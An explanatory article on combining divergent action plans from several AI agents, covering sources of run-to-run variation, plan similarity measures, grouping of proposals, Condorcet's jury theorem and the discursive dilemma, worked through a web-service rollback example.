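# How to aggregate divergent action plans from multiple AI agents

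## The problem: several agents, several plans, one decision

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a system that produces text, can also take actions. The model reads a task, calls a tool such as a web search or a server command, reads the result, and repeats this until it stops with an answer. A plan is a set or sequence of actions that an agent proposes to reach a goal. It may include numerical settings (restart four servers) and the beliefs that the actions are based on (the disk is full). A proposal is the plan that one agent, or one run of a model, puts forward.

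Companies and researchers often give the same task to several agents, or to one model several times, and get back different proposals, of which they can act on only one. For an arithmetic problem, they could take the most common answer, because every agent that gets the sum right returns the same number. But seven agents asked for a plan may return seven different texts, so that no answer is the most common. Aggregation means arriving at a single plan from such a set, or at a justified refusal to choose. Committees, juries and the builders of duplicated control computers faced versions of this problem long before language models, and much of the useful theory comes from research on them.

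### Why one task goes to several agents

Some very large agent teams mostly avoid the problem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents at the AI company Anthropic reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One lead agent split the work among 999 helpers, who claimed tasks and shared notes through a database. A grader then checked each submitted piece in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, so nobody had to choose between proofs by counting their supporters.

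Aggregation becomes necessary when every agent gets the whole task. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses "parallel scaling" to mean running the same agent K times independently, and treats combining the K results as the core problem. Multiple runs are useful because their quality varies, so the best run in a larger batch tends to be better. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. One run picked at random scores 5.4 on average, the better of two picked at random averages 7.1, and the best of all five scores 9.

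That calculation needs a way to score results. Wang and colleagues chose tasks that have one, such as making a program for a graphics chip run faster, where the running time can be measured. A plan for repairing a live service can't be tested this way until somebody carries it out.

Without a scorer, agents can produce a correct plan and still fail to choose it. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Going from one run to four raised the chance that at least one run was correct by about 50% on average. The agents then had to find the correct run themselves by judging each run separately, comparing runs in pairs, or taking a majority vote. Every method chose a correct run less often than the batch contained one, and in some cases extra runs made the final choice worse. Using GPT-5 as an outside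 judge generally worked less well than letting a model judge its own work. These were 2025 models, and the gap may be smaller for current ones.

### Why the proposals differ

A language model writes in small units called tokens, and normally picks each one at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, so one might expect repeated runs to produce identical text.

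*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports on 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of software repair tasks. Runs of the same task diverged early, often within the first few percent of their tokens, and the small differences grew into different repair strategies. Even at temperature zero, the success rate measured from a single run per task had a standard deviation above 1.5 percentage points.

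*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) lists several causes of divergence besides random sampling. Tools can return different results from one run to the next, which leads agents to take different next steps. Computers also round decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and occasionally this changes which token ranks highest. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis from Thinking Machines Lab that traces most of this numerical variation to server load. A busy server processes requests in larger batches, and batch size affects the arithmetic, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server.

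Some parts of a plan vary more than others. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or booking a meeting. The simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so every difference came from the models. The final texts matched exactly in under 5% of cases. The order of tool calls was much steadier, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical. The details the agents passed to the tools (dates, search terms, message texts) scored 0.69. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be steadier, though exact matches between free texts are unlikely with any model.

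### Four kinds of disagreement

Suppose a web service starts failing shortly after its owners install a new release, and several agents propose what to do.

Two agents may propose the same plan in different words. One writes "restore the previous version" and another "roll back last night's release". These agents agree, and the only task is to detect that, for instance with a plan distance, a number for how far two plans differ. Abichandani and colleagues use a language test that counts two actions as equivalent if each implies the other, and as a disagreement if they contradict each other. Yagubyan found that differences in the details of tool calls did not predict whether a run succeeded, since many were as trivial as "Alice" versus "alice". That finding may not hold for a setting such as the share of traffic to divert, where 20% and 90% are different plans.

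Agents may also choose different routes to the same goal. For example, one may go back to the old release while another repairs the new one. The agents can agree on every fact and both plans can succeed, in which case someone only has to pick one. If one route is faster or safer, it is the better choice, though that may become clear only afterwards. Differences in route still deserve some suspicion. Yagubyan counted 90.2% of runs as correct where a model's runs on a task mostly called the same tools in the same order, against 61.2% where the order varied more. Hard tasks may well cause both the variation and the failures.

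Third, the agents may disagree about the facts. For example, one attributes a fault to the new release, and another attributes it to a broken network cable. At most one of these causes can fully explain the fault, and the logs may show which, if either, does. In this case, the proposals are evidence about a question whose answer doesn't depend on the agents' views.

Finally, the agents may have different goals. One may prioritize restoring service within minutes, while another would accept an hour's outage to protect a single customer record. Checking the logs can't settle this disagreement. Such conflicts arise when agents work for different owners, or when a single owner hasn't stated the priorities and each agent assumes its own. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) argues that in tasks that turn on values, disagreement may be a stable property of the case, so a system that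 suppresses it loses information. Sometimes it is sensible to ask a human which goal matters more.

*Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) describes two views of voting that fit this division. In the first, voters want different things, and voting is a way to find a compromise that serves them well overall. In the second, some options really are better, each vote is a noisy estimate of which, and the purpose of voting is to infer the right answer. Clashes of goals belong under the first view and disputes over facts under the second. A choice of route also belongs under the second once the agents judge routes by the same measure, such as minutes of downtime.

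Real disputes are harder to sort into these kinds than the examples suggest. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), two graders read exchanges between agents that had to agree on moves across a grid. The graders agreed fairly well on whether a dispute was factual (0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and less well on disputes over strategy or how to name positions (0.48). Those non-factual disputes became more frequent as the models became more capable, while factual ones peaked among models of middling strength. If this pattern holds for other tasks, more capable agents will not eliminate disputes.

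### Rules, majorities and feasible plans

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines an aggregation rule as a function that assigns a collective decision to every possible list of votes. When agents propose plans, the votes are their proposals, and the decision is either one collective plan or no choice. Majority rule selects the option that more than half of the voters support. Plurality rule selects the option with the most votes, even if it lacks a majority. If five agents vote on four plans and the votes split 2-1-1-1, the plan with two votes wins under plurality rule, but no plan wins under majority rule.

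A plan is feasible if its steps can all be carried out together, in order, within the constraints of the task. Going back to the old release is feasible, and so is repairing the new one and leaving it running, but doing both is not. A rule that picks actions one at a time can therefore combine feasible proposals into an infeasible plan. This problem seldom arises in elections, because any candidate on the ballot can take office.

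Plurality has a good justification when one option is correct and, as *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) states, each voter picks it with some probability a and each wrong option with a smaller probability b. Suppose n agents vote independently and k of them choose plan X. If X is correct, the probability of those votes is a^k × b^(n − k). Because a is larger than b, this product grows with k, so the votes are most probable if the plan with the most votes is the correct one. Agents can meet this condition even if they are usually wrong. With ten possible plans, an agent that picks the correct one 30% of the time and spreads its errors evenly picks each wrong plan only about 8% of the time.

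Some sensible-looking rules have no justification of this sort. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that plurality and all other rules that award points by rank have one if voters' errors are independent and follow the same pattern for every voter, but that the Bucklin rule does not. The Bucklin rule counts each voter's first choice, then the top two, then the top three, until some option has the support of more than half the voters. It may still be a fair way to find a compromise, but no such pattern of errors makes its winner the best guess at the correct answer.

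### Condorcet's jury theorem

Nicolas de Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting a majority in 1785. His jury theorem applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that all voters have the same competence, meaning the same probability of answering correctly, and that this probability is above one half. It also assumes that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is correct rises with the number of voters (taking odd numbers to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

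Take three agents with a competence of 0.7. All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, where the 3 counts the ways of choosing the one that errs. The majority is correct in either case, so its probability of being correct is 0.784. In general, for n agents with competence c, one adds up

C(n, k) × cᵏ × (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

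for every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of n. At a competence of 0.7 this gives:

| Number of agents | Probability of a correct majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 0.87 |

When competence is above one half, each extra pair of agents improves the majority's accuracy less than the pair before it. When competence is below one half, adding agents makes a wrong decision more likely. With a competence of 0.4, a majority vote among three agents is right with probability 0.35, and among seven with probability 0.29. Competence also depends on the question, so a model that is right about most faults may be wrong about an unusual one more often than not. The votes may also not be independent, because voters who rely on the same misleading evidence tend to be wrong together.

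The theorem applies to actions as well as beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the decision only has to be capable of being correct or incorrect, as a conviction is, depending on what the defendant did. A decision to roll back a release can meet this condition too. The theorem doesn't help when agents have conflicting goals, because there is no correct answer for the majority to approach.

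### Seven agents and a failing web service

One example will serve for comparing the methods. Seven agents advise the owners of a failing web service on whether to roll back, that is, to replace the new release with the old one. The decision rests on two premises, beliefs that the conclusion depends on:

- p: the new release caused the fault.
- q: going back to the old release loses no data.

All seven agents agree that the owners should roll back if and only if both premises hold. If the release did not cause the fault, removing it will not help, and if removing it destroys customers' data, the cure is too expensive. The agents differ over the premises:

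| Agents | p | q | Own recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | accept | accept | roll back |
| Two | accept | reject | do not roll back |
| Two | reject | accept | do not roll back |

Each agent's recommendation follows from its beliefs and the shared rule. The agents also have the same goal, so their disagreement about the rollback comes from different beliefs about the facts.

Each agent also names the percentage of traffic to divert from the failing servers as a first step. In ascending order, the seven figures are 10, 20, 20, 25, 30, 35 and 90, and this order does not correspond to the rows of the table. The right percentage depends on a fact, how much traffic the spare servers can carry, and on a value judgment, how the owners weigh slow pages for everyone against errors for some. The outlier, 90, may come from a faulty agent or from the only agent to notice that the failing servers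 are about to stop altogether, and the numbers alone are not enough to tell which.

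## When two plans count as the same

If we count three of the seven agents as votes for a rollback, we assume that their differently worded plans recommend the same thing. Every vote on plans needs a test for whether two plans are the same, and the choice of test can decide which plan wins. Suppose five of the agents write out their steps in full. Agents 1, 2 and 3 recommend the rollback, with a database backup as a precaution. Agents 4 and 5 predict that a rollback would lose data, so they recommend repairing the new release instead.

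- Agent 1: back up the database, roll back.
- Agent 2: roll back, back up the database.
- Agent 3: back up the database, roll back, notify customers.
- Agents 4 and 5, in different words: patch the new release, restart the servers.

| Plans count as the same if they have | Groups of agents | Plurality winner |
|---|---|---|
| identical text | 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 | none |
| the same actions in the same order | 1 / 2 / 3 / 4, 5 | patch |
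| the same set of actions | 1, 2 / 3 / 4, 5 | tie |
| the same release running at the end | 1, 2, 3 / 4, 5 | roll back |

Under the stricter tests, the agents that support the rollback split their votes. Comparing plans only by which release ends up running combines those votes, but it also counts Agent 2's plan as the same as Agent 1's, even though Agent 2 backs up the database after the rollback, when the data may already be gone.

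### From identical wording to identical outcomes

The simplest test is whether two plans have identical text, but it would split almost every vote. Normalization helps by having a program or a language model rewrite each step as a standard action name with its settings, so that "restore the previous version" and "roll back last night's release" both become "rollback, version 41". Someone has to choose which details to keep, such as the percentage of traffic to divert.

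Once the steps have standard names, a system can compare the plans as sequences, multisets or sets. A sequence keeps the order of the steps. A multiset ignores the order but counts repetitions, so restarting a server three times differs from restarting it once. A set ignores both order and repetitions.

Other tests compare the effects of actions. They come from automated planning, a branch of AI in which programs search for a series of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment, such as "the old release is running". *Domain Independent Approaches for Finding Diverse Plans* (Srivastava, Nguyen and colleagues, 2007) compares plans by their actions, the states they pass through, and their causal links. A causal link exists when one action makes true a fact that a later action needs. For example, a backup creates the saved copy that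 a later step uses to restore the records.

These tests can contradict each other. Srivastava and colleagues describe three plans that reach the same three goals. The parallel plan carries out three actions at once, the sequential plan carries out the same actions one after another, and the substitute plan keeps the first action but replaces the other two. The parallel and sequential plans match in their actions and causal links. But the sequential plan matches the substitute plan in its states, because the same facts hold after each step, while the parallel plan has no states between start and finish. So the tests can't be ranked from strictest to loosest, with each one merging all the plans that the stricter ones merge.

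The loosest test compares only the plans' end states. These have to include side effects, such as lost records, or else all plans that achieve the goal would count as the same. Even then, the test does not cover what happens along the way, such as an hour of downtime.

### Distances between plans

A distance replaces the yes or no of these tests with a number. Saetti and Scala (2025), in *Optimally stable plan repair*, use one that Fox and colleagues introduced in 2006. It treats two plans π and π′ as multisets of actions:

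D(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|

Here π \ π′ stands for the actions in π that π′ lacks, and the bars mean "the number of". In Saetti and Scala's example, an agent crosses a grid to fetch a key, following a plan of seven moves. After the first move it finds a wall. A direct detour takes six moves and shares only the last with the original plan. Five of its moves are new and six old ones drop out, so the distance is 5 + 6 = 11. A detour of eight moves goes around the wall and rejoins the old path. Four of its moves are new and three old ones drop out, so the distance is 4 + 3 = 7, which makes the longer detour closer to the original plan.

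This count depends on length. A distance of 7 is small between two plans of 100 steps, but plans of three and four steps with a distance of 7 have nothing in common. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011), in *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, an extension of the 2007 work, therefore divide by the number of different actions in the two plans together. With A(p) for the set of actions in plan p, the action distance is

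δ_A(p, p′) = 1 − |A(p) ∩ A(p′)| / |A(p) ∪ A(p′)|

where ∩ means "in both" and ∪ means "in at least one". The result runs from 0 (same set) to 1 (nothing shared). On the grid, the direct detour shares one of 12 different moves with the original plan, for a distance of 0.92, and the longer detour shares four of 11, for 0.64. The causal-link distance is the same formula with causal links in place of actions.

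The state distance compares the plans step by step. If the longer plan has k steps and the shorter one m, then

δ_S(p, p′) = (1/k) × [Δ(s₁, s′₁) + … + Δ(sₘ, s′ₘ) + (k − m)]

where sᵢ and s′ᵢ are the states after step i, and Δ is again 1 minus the share of facts in common. Each step that the shorter plan lacks counts as a complete difference. Alternatively, one can assume that the shorter plan stays in its final state while the longer one finishes. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, two plans with no action in common have an action distance of 1, but a state distance of 0.72 by the formula above and 0.5 by the alternative.

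Srivastava and colleagues also tested how the three distances relate by having a planner produce sets of delivery plans at least a given distance apart. When they required a minimum action distance, the plans differed more by states (1.26 times as much) and by causal links (1.99 times). When they required a minimum state distance, the action distance was about half as large. So in these problems, plans with very different actions usually differed in their states and causal links too, but plans with mostly the same actions could still pass through quite different states.

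Two plans with the same steps in a different order can count as identical, half different or completely different, depending on the formula. Suppose Agent 1 proposes a backup and then a rollback (AB), and Agent 2 proposes the reverse (BA). Both distances based on unordered actions are 0, which means the plans are identical. Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, instead find the longest series of actions that appears in the same order in both plans, here a single action. They count the actions each plan has outside that series and divide the total by the combined length of the plans, which gives (1 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 0.5. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. Turning AB into BA takes two edits, and dividing by the length of the longer plan gives 1, which means the plans are completely different.

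None of these numbers depends on what A and B do. If A were "notify customers" and B "divert traffic", the order might not matter and 0 would be the best answer. Patrón and Birch partly address this by adding the share of facts that differ between the two end states. They combine the parts into a similarity score, by default with equal weights. Suppose a state consists of 100 facts and the end states of the two orders differ in one of them, whether the customer data still exists. The score is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.745. Losing all the customer data lowers it by only 0.005, because every fact has the same weight.

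### Repairs: padding, landmarks and compression

When the distance between plans is based on their actions, a planner can increase it by adding pointless steps. Roberts, Howe and Ray (2014), in *Evaluating Diversity In Classical Planning*, used several programs to generate many different plans. One program, which used the multiset distance to guide its search, returned 1,848 plans for eight problems about moving crates, but only 54 remained after the researchers removed plans that merely reordered or padded others. Their uniqueness measure treats two plans as the same if one contains all the actions of the other. This removes padding, but it would also treat "roll back" and "roll back, then delete the backups" as the same plan.

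Interchangeable resources cause the opposite error, making equivalent plans look different. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2023) compares two 15-step plans for moving crates that differ only in whether they use truck 0 or truck 1. Nine of the 15 steps name the truck, so the plans share only six of their 24 distinct actions, a similarity of 0.25.

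Comparing plans by their landmarks can separate the rollback from the repair while ignoring wording and the choice of server. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) describes a landmark as a fact that is true at some point in every plan for a task. A disjunctive landmark is a set of facts of which at least one must become true. For the failing web service, such a set might be "the old release is running" and "a repaired release is running". Bryce proposed a landmark distance in 2014, which compares how plans pass through their landmarks. Landmarks can be hard to find, since even checking whether one fact is a landmark can be as hard as planning itself.

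Abdelwahed and colleagues avoid most of that work by using only the goals stated in the task. They write one letter per step to show which goal it achieved, if any, then count the positions where two plans' letters differ. The plans with swapped trucks score a similarity of 1. The measure also distinguishes two crate plans that have identical actions but achieve the goals in a different order. But it records only the position of a step that achieves no goal, so replacing a harmless step with a dangerous one may not change the score.

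Goldman and Kuter (2015), in *Measuring Plan Diversity*, objected that the existing distances lacked a theoretical basis and could give inconsistent results for the same plans. They proposed to ask how much new information one plan adds to the other. In theory, the information in a text is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No program can compute this length in general, so they used file compression as an approximation. If C(x) is the size of text x after compression and xy is the two texts joined together, the normalized compression distance is

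NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose two plans compress to 100 and 120 bytes. If they compress to 130 bytes together, they share a lot and the distance is (130 − 100) / 120 = 0.25. If they compress to 220 bytes together, they share nothing and the distance is 1.

Compression distance is also flawed, because it depends on the length of the texts and on how often each character occurs. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had to correct for both when they applied it to chat answers from 38 models. They shuffled the bytes of every answer 20 times, measured the distances between the shuffled versions, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled distances did not predict. Plans from agents that write at different lengths would probably need a similar correction.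 Even with that correction, "roll back" and "do not roll back" would be a small distance apart because they share most of their wording, although they are opposite plans.

### Measures for language-model agents

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) adapts several of these measures to agents that talk to a user and call tools. First-action match checks whether two runs begin with the same type of action. Action-set overlap is the share of action types that the runs have in common, and action-edit similarity is 1 minus the normalized edit distance between their sequences of action types.

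The researchers tested five models on 478 tasks, mostly customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Each model did every task once at temperature zero and three more times with some randomness. For each measure, they averaged the similarity between the temperature-zero run and the other three, then checked whether runs with a high average were more likely to succeed. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run ranks above a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

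First-action match was almost useless on the customer-service tasks, averaging 0.54, because nearly every run starts with a message to the customer. Action-set overlap was among the best measures, reaching 0.82 for one model on the airline tasks and 0.85 for another on the telecom tasks. Action-edit similarity often did about as well, but in one case it scored 0.29 where action-set overlap scored 0.69. That case had only ten successful runs, and margins of error across all cases were typically about 0.1 either way, so the ranking of the better measures is uncertain.

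Predicting success is also an indirect test of sameness. A weak model may repeat the same failing plan, and then even a perfect measure of sameness would predict success badly. All three measures also ignore the settings passed to the tools, so they treat diverting 20% of traffic and diverting 90% as the same action.

### Sorting proposals into groups

To count votes, a system has to group similar plans. The usual method is to choose a threshold and group plans whose similarity exceeds it. Sohrabi, Riabov and colleagues (2016) did this in *Finding Diverse High-Quality Plans for Hypothesis Generation*. Each plan represented a possible explanation of suspicious network activity, and many plans differed in only one or two steps. A higher threshold produced more groups.

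Any of the formulas above can measure the similarity. For free text, a common choice is to compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Tieman and Markou used embeddings as a baseline and measured similarity by the angle between two lists. Embeddings handle differences in wording well, but a single list represents the whole plan, so changing one step out of thirty may barely change it.

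A system can also use a language model to judge whether two plans are equivalent. Bouchard and Chauhan gave a model pairs of complete runs and had it classify two runs as equivalent if they led to the same final state and answer, regardless of the wording, the order of tool calls or the number of retries. They tested it on 1,365 pairs in which at least one run had reached the correct state, so the final database could show whether the two runs were equivalent. The model was right about 88% of the pairs it classified as equivalent, and it identified 93% of the pairs that were equivalent. A larger model gave the same classification for 91% of airline pairs.

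These are good results, but the check left out pairs in which both runs failed, where the judge could mistake two different errors for the same plan. The judge also saw what the tools returned, whereas a judge that compares plans before execution has to predict their effects, which is harder.

Whatever the measure, a threshold that is too low merges plans that differ in one dangerous step. For example, two 20-step plans might share 19 steps, but one ends with "check the old backups" and the other with "delete the old backups". They have 19 of 21 distinct actions in common, a similarity of 0.90. A threshold that is too high splits plans that differ only in wording or trivial details, so a popular plan loses votes. The two crate plans with swapped trucks had a similarity of 0.25. No threshold on action overlap gets both pairs right, because any value low enough to merge the truck plans also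 merges the backup plans.

Wrongly splitting equivalent plans is usually safer than wrongly merging different ones. A wrong split tends to leave no plan with a majority, which the owners notice. A wrong merger looks like strong agreement, and the system may then pick the dangerous version to represent the group. One precaution is to require an exact match on irreversible actions, such as deleting data, and to apply the threshold only to the remaining steps.

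### Why groups can chain

Sameness in the strict sense is transitive: if X is the same as Y and Y is the same as Z, then X is the same as Z. Closeness within a tolerance is not. The seven agents proposed diverting 10, 20, 20, 25, 30, 35 and 90 percent of traffic. With a tolerance of 10 points, 10 agrees with 20, 20 with 30, and 30 with 35, but 10 and 35 are 25 points apart. The groups therefore depend on the rule for joining one:

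| A proposal joins a group if it is within 10 points of | Resulting groups |
|---|---|
| any member | 10, 20, 20, 25, 30, 35 / 90 |
| the group's first member, starting from 10 and going up | 10, 20, 20 / 25, 30, 35 / 90 |
| the group's first member, starting from 25 | 20, 20, 25, 30, 35 / 10 / 90 |
| every member, forming the largest group first | 20, 20, 25, 30 / 10 / 35 / 90 |

Depending on how they are grouped, the same seven numbers produce a largest group of six, three, five or four, which can determine whether there is a majority. Single-link clustering, which adds a plan to a group if it matches any member, allows the longest chains. Comparing each plan with one representative per group was the fastest method that Sohrabi and colleagues tried, but the result can depend on which plan comes first, as the table shows. Requiring a plan to match every member of a group prevents chains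 but may separate close neighbors such as 30 and 35. Engineers face the same problem when they build voters for numerical readings.

Chains also magnify the effect of a judging model's errors. Suppose four agents propose a rollback and three propose a repair, which makes 12 pairs across the two camps. If the judge wrongly calls 5% of such pairs equivalent, and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false link is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46. With single-link clustering, one false link merges all seven proposals into a unanimous vote.

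One way to avoid chains is to group plans by chosen features. In *Behaviour Planning*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2024) label each plan with its values for a few such features, and count plans as the same if their labels match exactly. For a robot rover collecting samples, the features might be the number of rovers and the order of the samples. For the web service, they could be which release ends up running, whether a backup comes before any change, and roughly how much traffic the plan diverts. *From Stories to Cities to Games* (2026) uses the same approach to produce stories with different plots. Exact matching is transitive, and unlike a single similarity score, the labels show how two plans differ.

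Someone has to choose the features, however, and plans that differ only in a feature nobody thought of will be grouped together. Numerical settings also have to be divided into bands, which can separate close values and group more distant ones. With bands of 0–24, 25–49 and 50–100 percent, the proposals to divert 20% and 25% fall into different groups, while those to divert 25% and 35% count as the same.

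## Voting on the reasons or voting on the action

Once a system has sorted the proposals into groups, the seven agents can vote on the rollback, which fails 3 to 4. They could also vote separately on the two beliefs behind it. Both pass, and by the agents' own rule the owners should then roll back. No agent changes its mind between the votes, so the decision depends on which question the owners ask.

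### From a court to any group that decides by reasons

Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) describes three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
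| Judge X | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge Y | no | yes | no |
| Judge Z | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge reasons correctly, but the majority's three answers contradict each other. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. *Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, 2016) traces the example to Kornhauser and Sager's 1993 work. The mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson had described a similar puzzle in 1837.

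Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, argued that the problem is not specific to law. In his example, a company's employee-owners consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to give it up if the danger is serious and the protection would work. A majority thinks the danger is serious, a different majority thinks the protection would work, and only one employee in three believes both. Pettit called this the discursive dilemma, in which majorities on logically linked questions contradict each other although every voter is consistent. With two premises, it arises whenever each premise has majority support but only a minority of agents accepts both.

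The reverse can happen when either reason alone is enough. Pettit's employees would install a time clock if it raised productivity or if it reassured everyone that their colleagues were doing their share. One employee accepts the first reason, another accepts the second, and the third accepts neither. The employees therefore reject each reason by 2 to 1 but vote for the clock by the same margin.

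### Two procedures, two decisions

The premise-based procedure takes a majority vote on each premise and derives the action from the results. The conclusion-based procedure takes a majority vote on the action and ignores the reasons. For the failing web service, they give opposite answers:

| Agents | p: the release caused the fault | q: going back loses no data | Roll back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | yes | yes | yes |
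| Two | yes | no | no |
| Two | no | yes | no |
| Votes | 5 to 2 for | 5 to 2 for | 3 to 4 against |

Pettit describes a drawback of each choice. If the owners follow the vote on the action, they leave the new release running while officially accepting two beliefs that imply they should remove it. If they follow the votes on the premises, they remove it even though four of their seven advisers oppose doing so.

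When the action requires both premises, any majority for the rollback is also a majority for each premise, so the premise-based procedure rolls back whenever the conclusion-based procedure does. It can also roll back when no majority favors doing so. It therefore acts more often, both when it should and when it shouldn't. In cases like the time clock, where one reason is enough, the conclusion-based procedure acts more often.

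### Which procedure finds the right action

If the premises are matters of fact, one can ask which procedure gets the action right more often. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, answered this by extending Condorcet's jury theorem to two premises. *Democracy and Argument*, a shorter version of the work, gives the formulas. Bovens and Rabinowicz keep the theorem's assumptions that agents are equally competent and independent of each other. They also assume that an agent's competence c is the same for both premises, whether these are true or false, and that its judgments of the two premises are independent.

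If seven agents each have a competence of 0.7, the jury formula gives a probability of M ≈ 0.874 that a majority is right about a single premise.

The accuracy of the premise-based procedure then depends on which premises are true:

- If both are true, the majority has to be right about both, with probability M² ≈ 0.76.
- If one is true, the procedure errs only if the majority accepts the false premise and also accepts the true one. Its accuracy is 1 − M(1 − M) ≈ 0.89.
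- If neither is true, it errs only if the majority accepts both. Its accuracy is 1 − (1 − M)² ≈ 0.98.

For the conclusion-based procedure, the same reasoning applies to each agent separately, with c in place of M. A single agent recommends the right action with probability c² = 0.49 if both premises are true, 1 − c(1 − c) = 0.79 if one is, and 1 − (1 − c)² = 0.91 if neither is. These probabilities replace 0.7 in the jury formula.

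| True premises | One agent | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| one | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| neither | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

The first row explains most of the difference. An agent that is right about each premise 70% of the time is right about both less than half of the time. It is therefore more likely to oppose a correct rollback than to support it, and a majority vote on the action makes the wrong outcome even more likely. The same tendency to oppose rollbacks helps when a rollback is wrong.

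To compare the procedures overall, one needs prior probabilities, that is, how likely the premises are before anyone votes. Suppose each premise is true with probability t, independently of the other. Both are then true with probability t², exactly one with 2t(1 − t), and neither with (1 − t)². Weighting the rows of the table accordingly gives:

| Prior t for each premise | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
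|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

With seven such agents, the premise-based procedure is more accurate if t is above about 0.37. In general, Bovens and Rabinowicz found that it is better for most values, and that the conclusion-based procedure tends to be better when voters are few and less competent and the premises are probably false.

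These averages weight both kinds of error equally, which may be wrong for a live service. When exactly one premise is true, the premise-based procedure rolls back by mistake in 11% of cases, compared with 4% for the conclusion-based procedure. When both are true, the premise-based procedure misses a needed rollback in 24% of cases, compared with 52%. If a mistaken rollback would destroy customers' records and a missed one would mean another hour of slow pages, the owners may reasonably prefer the conclusion-based procedure despite its lower average accuracy.

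Both procedures also ignore the size of the majorities. Under the same assumptions, a 5 to 2 vote for a premise is (0.7/0.3)³ ≈ 12.7 times as probable if the premise is true as if it is false. With t = 0.5, each premise in the web-service example therefore has a 0.93 probability of being true, and the probability that both are true is 0.86, so the owners should probably roll back. Even with t = 0.3, where the conclusion-based procedure does better on average, the probability that both are true is 0.71. If both premises had passed by only 4 to 3, that probability would be 0.49 with t = 0.5 and 0.25 with t = 0.3. Narrow majorities on several premises are therefore weak grounds for an irreversible action.

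### Right for the right reasons

A group can reach the right decision by luck, even when its premises are false. Suppose the release did not cause the fault and rolling it back would lose no data. If the majority gets both premises wrong, the owners correctly leave the release in place, but they may then spend the afternoon protecting data that was never in danger while the actual fault continues.

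Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore also calculated how often each procedure is right for the right reasons. For the premise-based procedure, a majority must be right about each premise, which has probability M² ≈ 0.76 whichever premises are true. For the conclusion-based procedure, they required more than half of the agents to be right about both premises, which has probability 0.48 with seven agents. The premise-based procedure can never do worse on this measure, because if four agents are right about both premises, a majority is right about each.

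In *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, Hartmann and Sprenger (2011) considered this comparison unfair because the plain conclusion-based procedure gives no verdict on the premises, and the modified version counts as wrong whenever no set of beliefs has an absolute majority. They proposed a stronger rival, the situation-based procedure, which adopts the complete set of beliefs that the most agents hold. Their opening example is a city council that divides over a new harbor as the seven agents divide over the rollback. The largest group, with three members, accepts both premises, so the situation-based procedure leads to building the harbor, as the premise-based one does. With seven agents of competence 0.7, the situation-based procedure is right about both premises about 71% of the time (ties broken at random), much closer than the modified version to the premise-based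 procedure's 76%.

Hartmann and Sprenger then proved that the premise-based procedure is still the best of all "unbiased" procedures, those that don't lean toward accepting or rejecting a premise. If every agent reversed its answer on one premise, an unbiased procedure would reverse its verdict on that premise and keep its verdicts on the others. The result covers any number of premises and any logical rule that connects them to the action. The premises may have any prior probabilities and may tend to be true together, but the agents must have the same competence, above one half, and judge independently.

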